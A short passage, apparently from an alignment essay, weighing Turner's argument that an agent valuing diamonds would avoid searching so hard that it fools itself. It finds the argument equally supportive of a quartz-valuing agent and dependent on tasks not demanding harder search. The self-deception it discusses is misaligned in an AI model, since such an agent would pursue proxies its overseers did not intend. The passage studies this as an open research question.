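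Turner answers that an agent that cares about diamonds would foresee that searching too hard could lead it to fool itself, and would avoid becoming that kind of agent. This is a reason to expect some stability, but it applies equally to an agent that cares about quartz. It also holds only if the agent can get what it wants without searching much harder, and it is an open question whether difficult tasks allow this.
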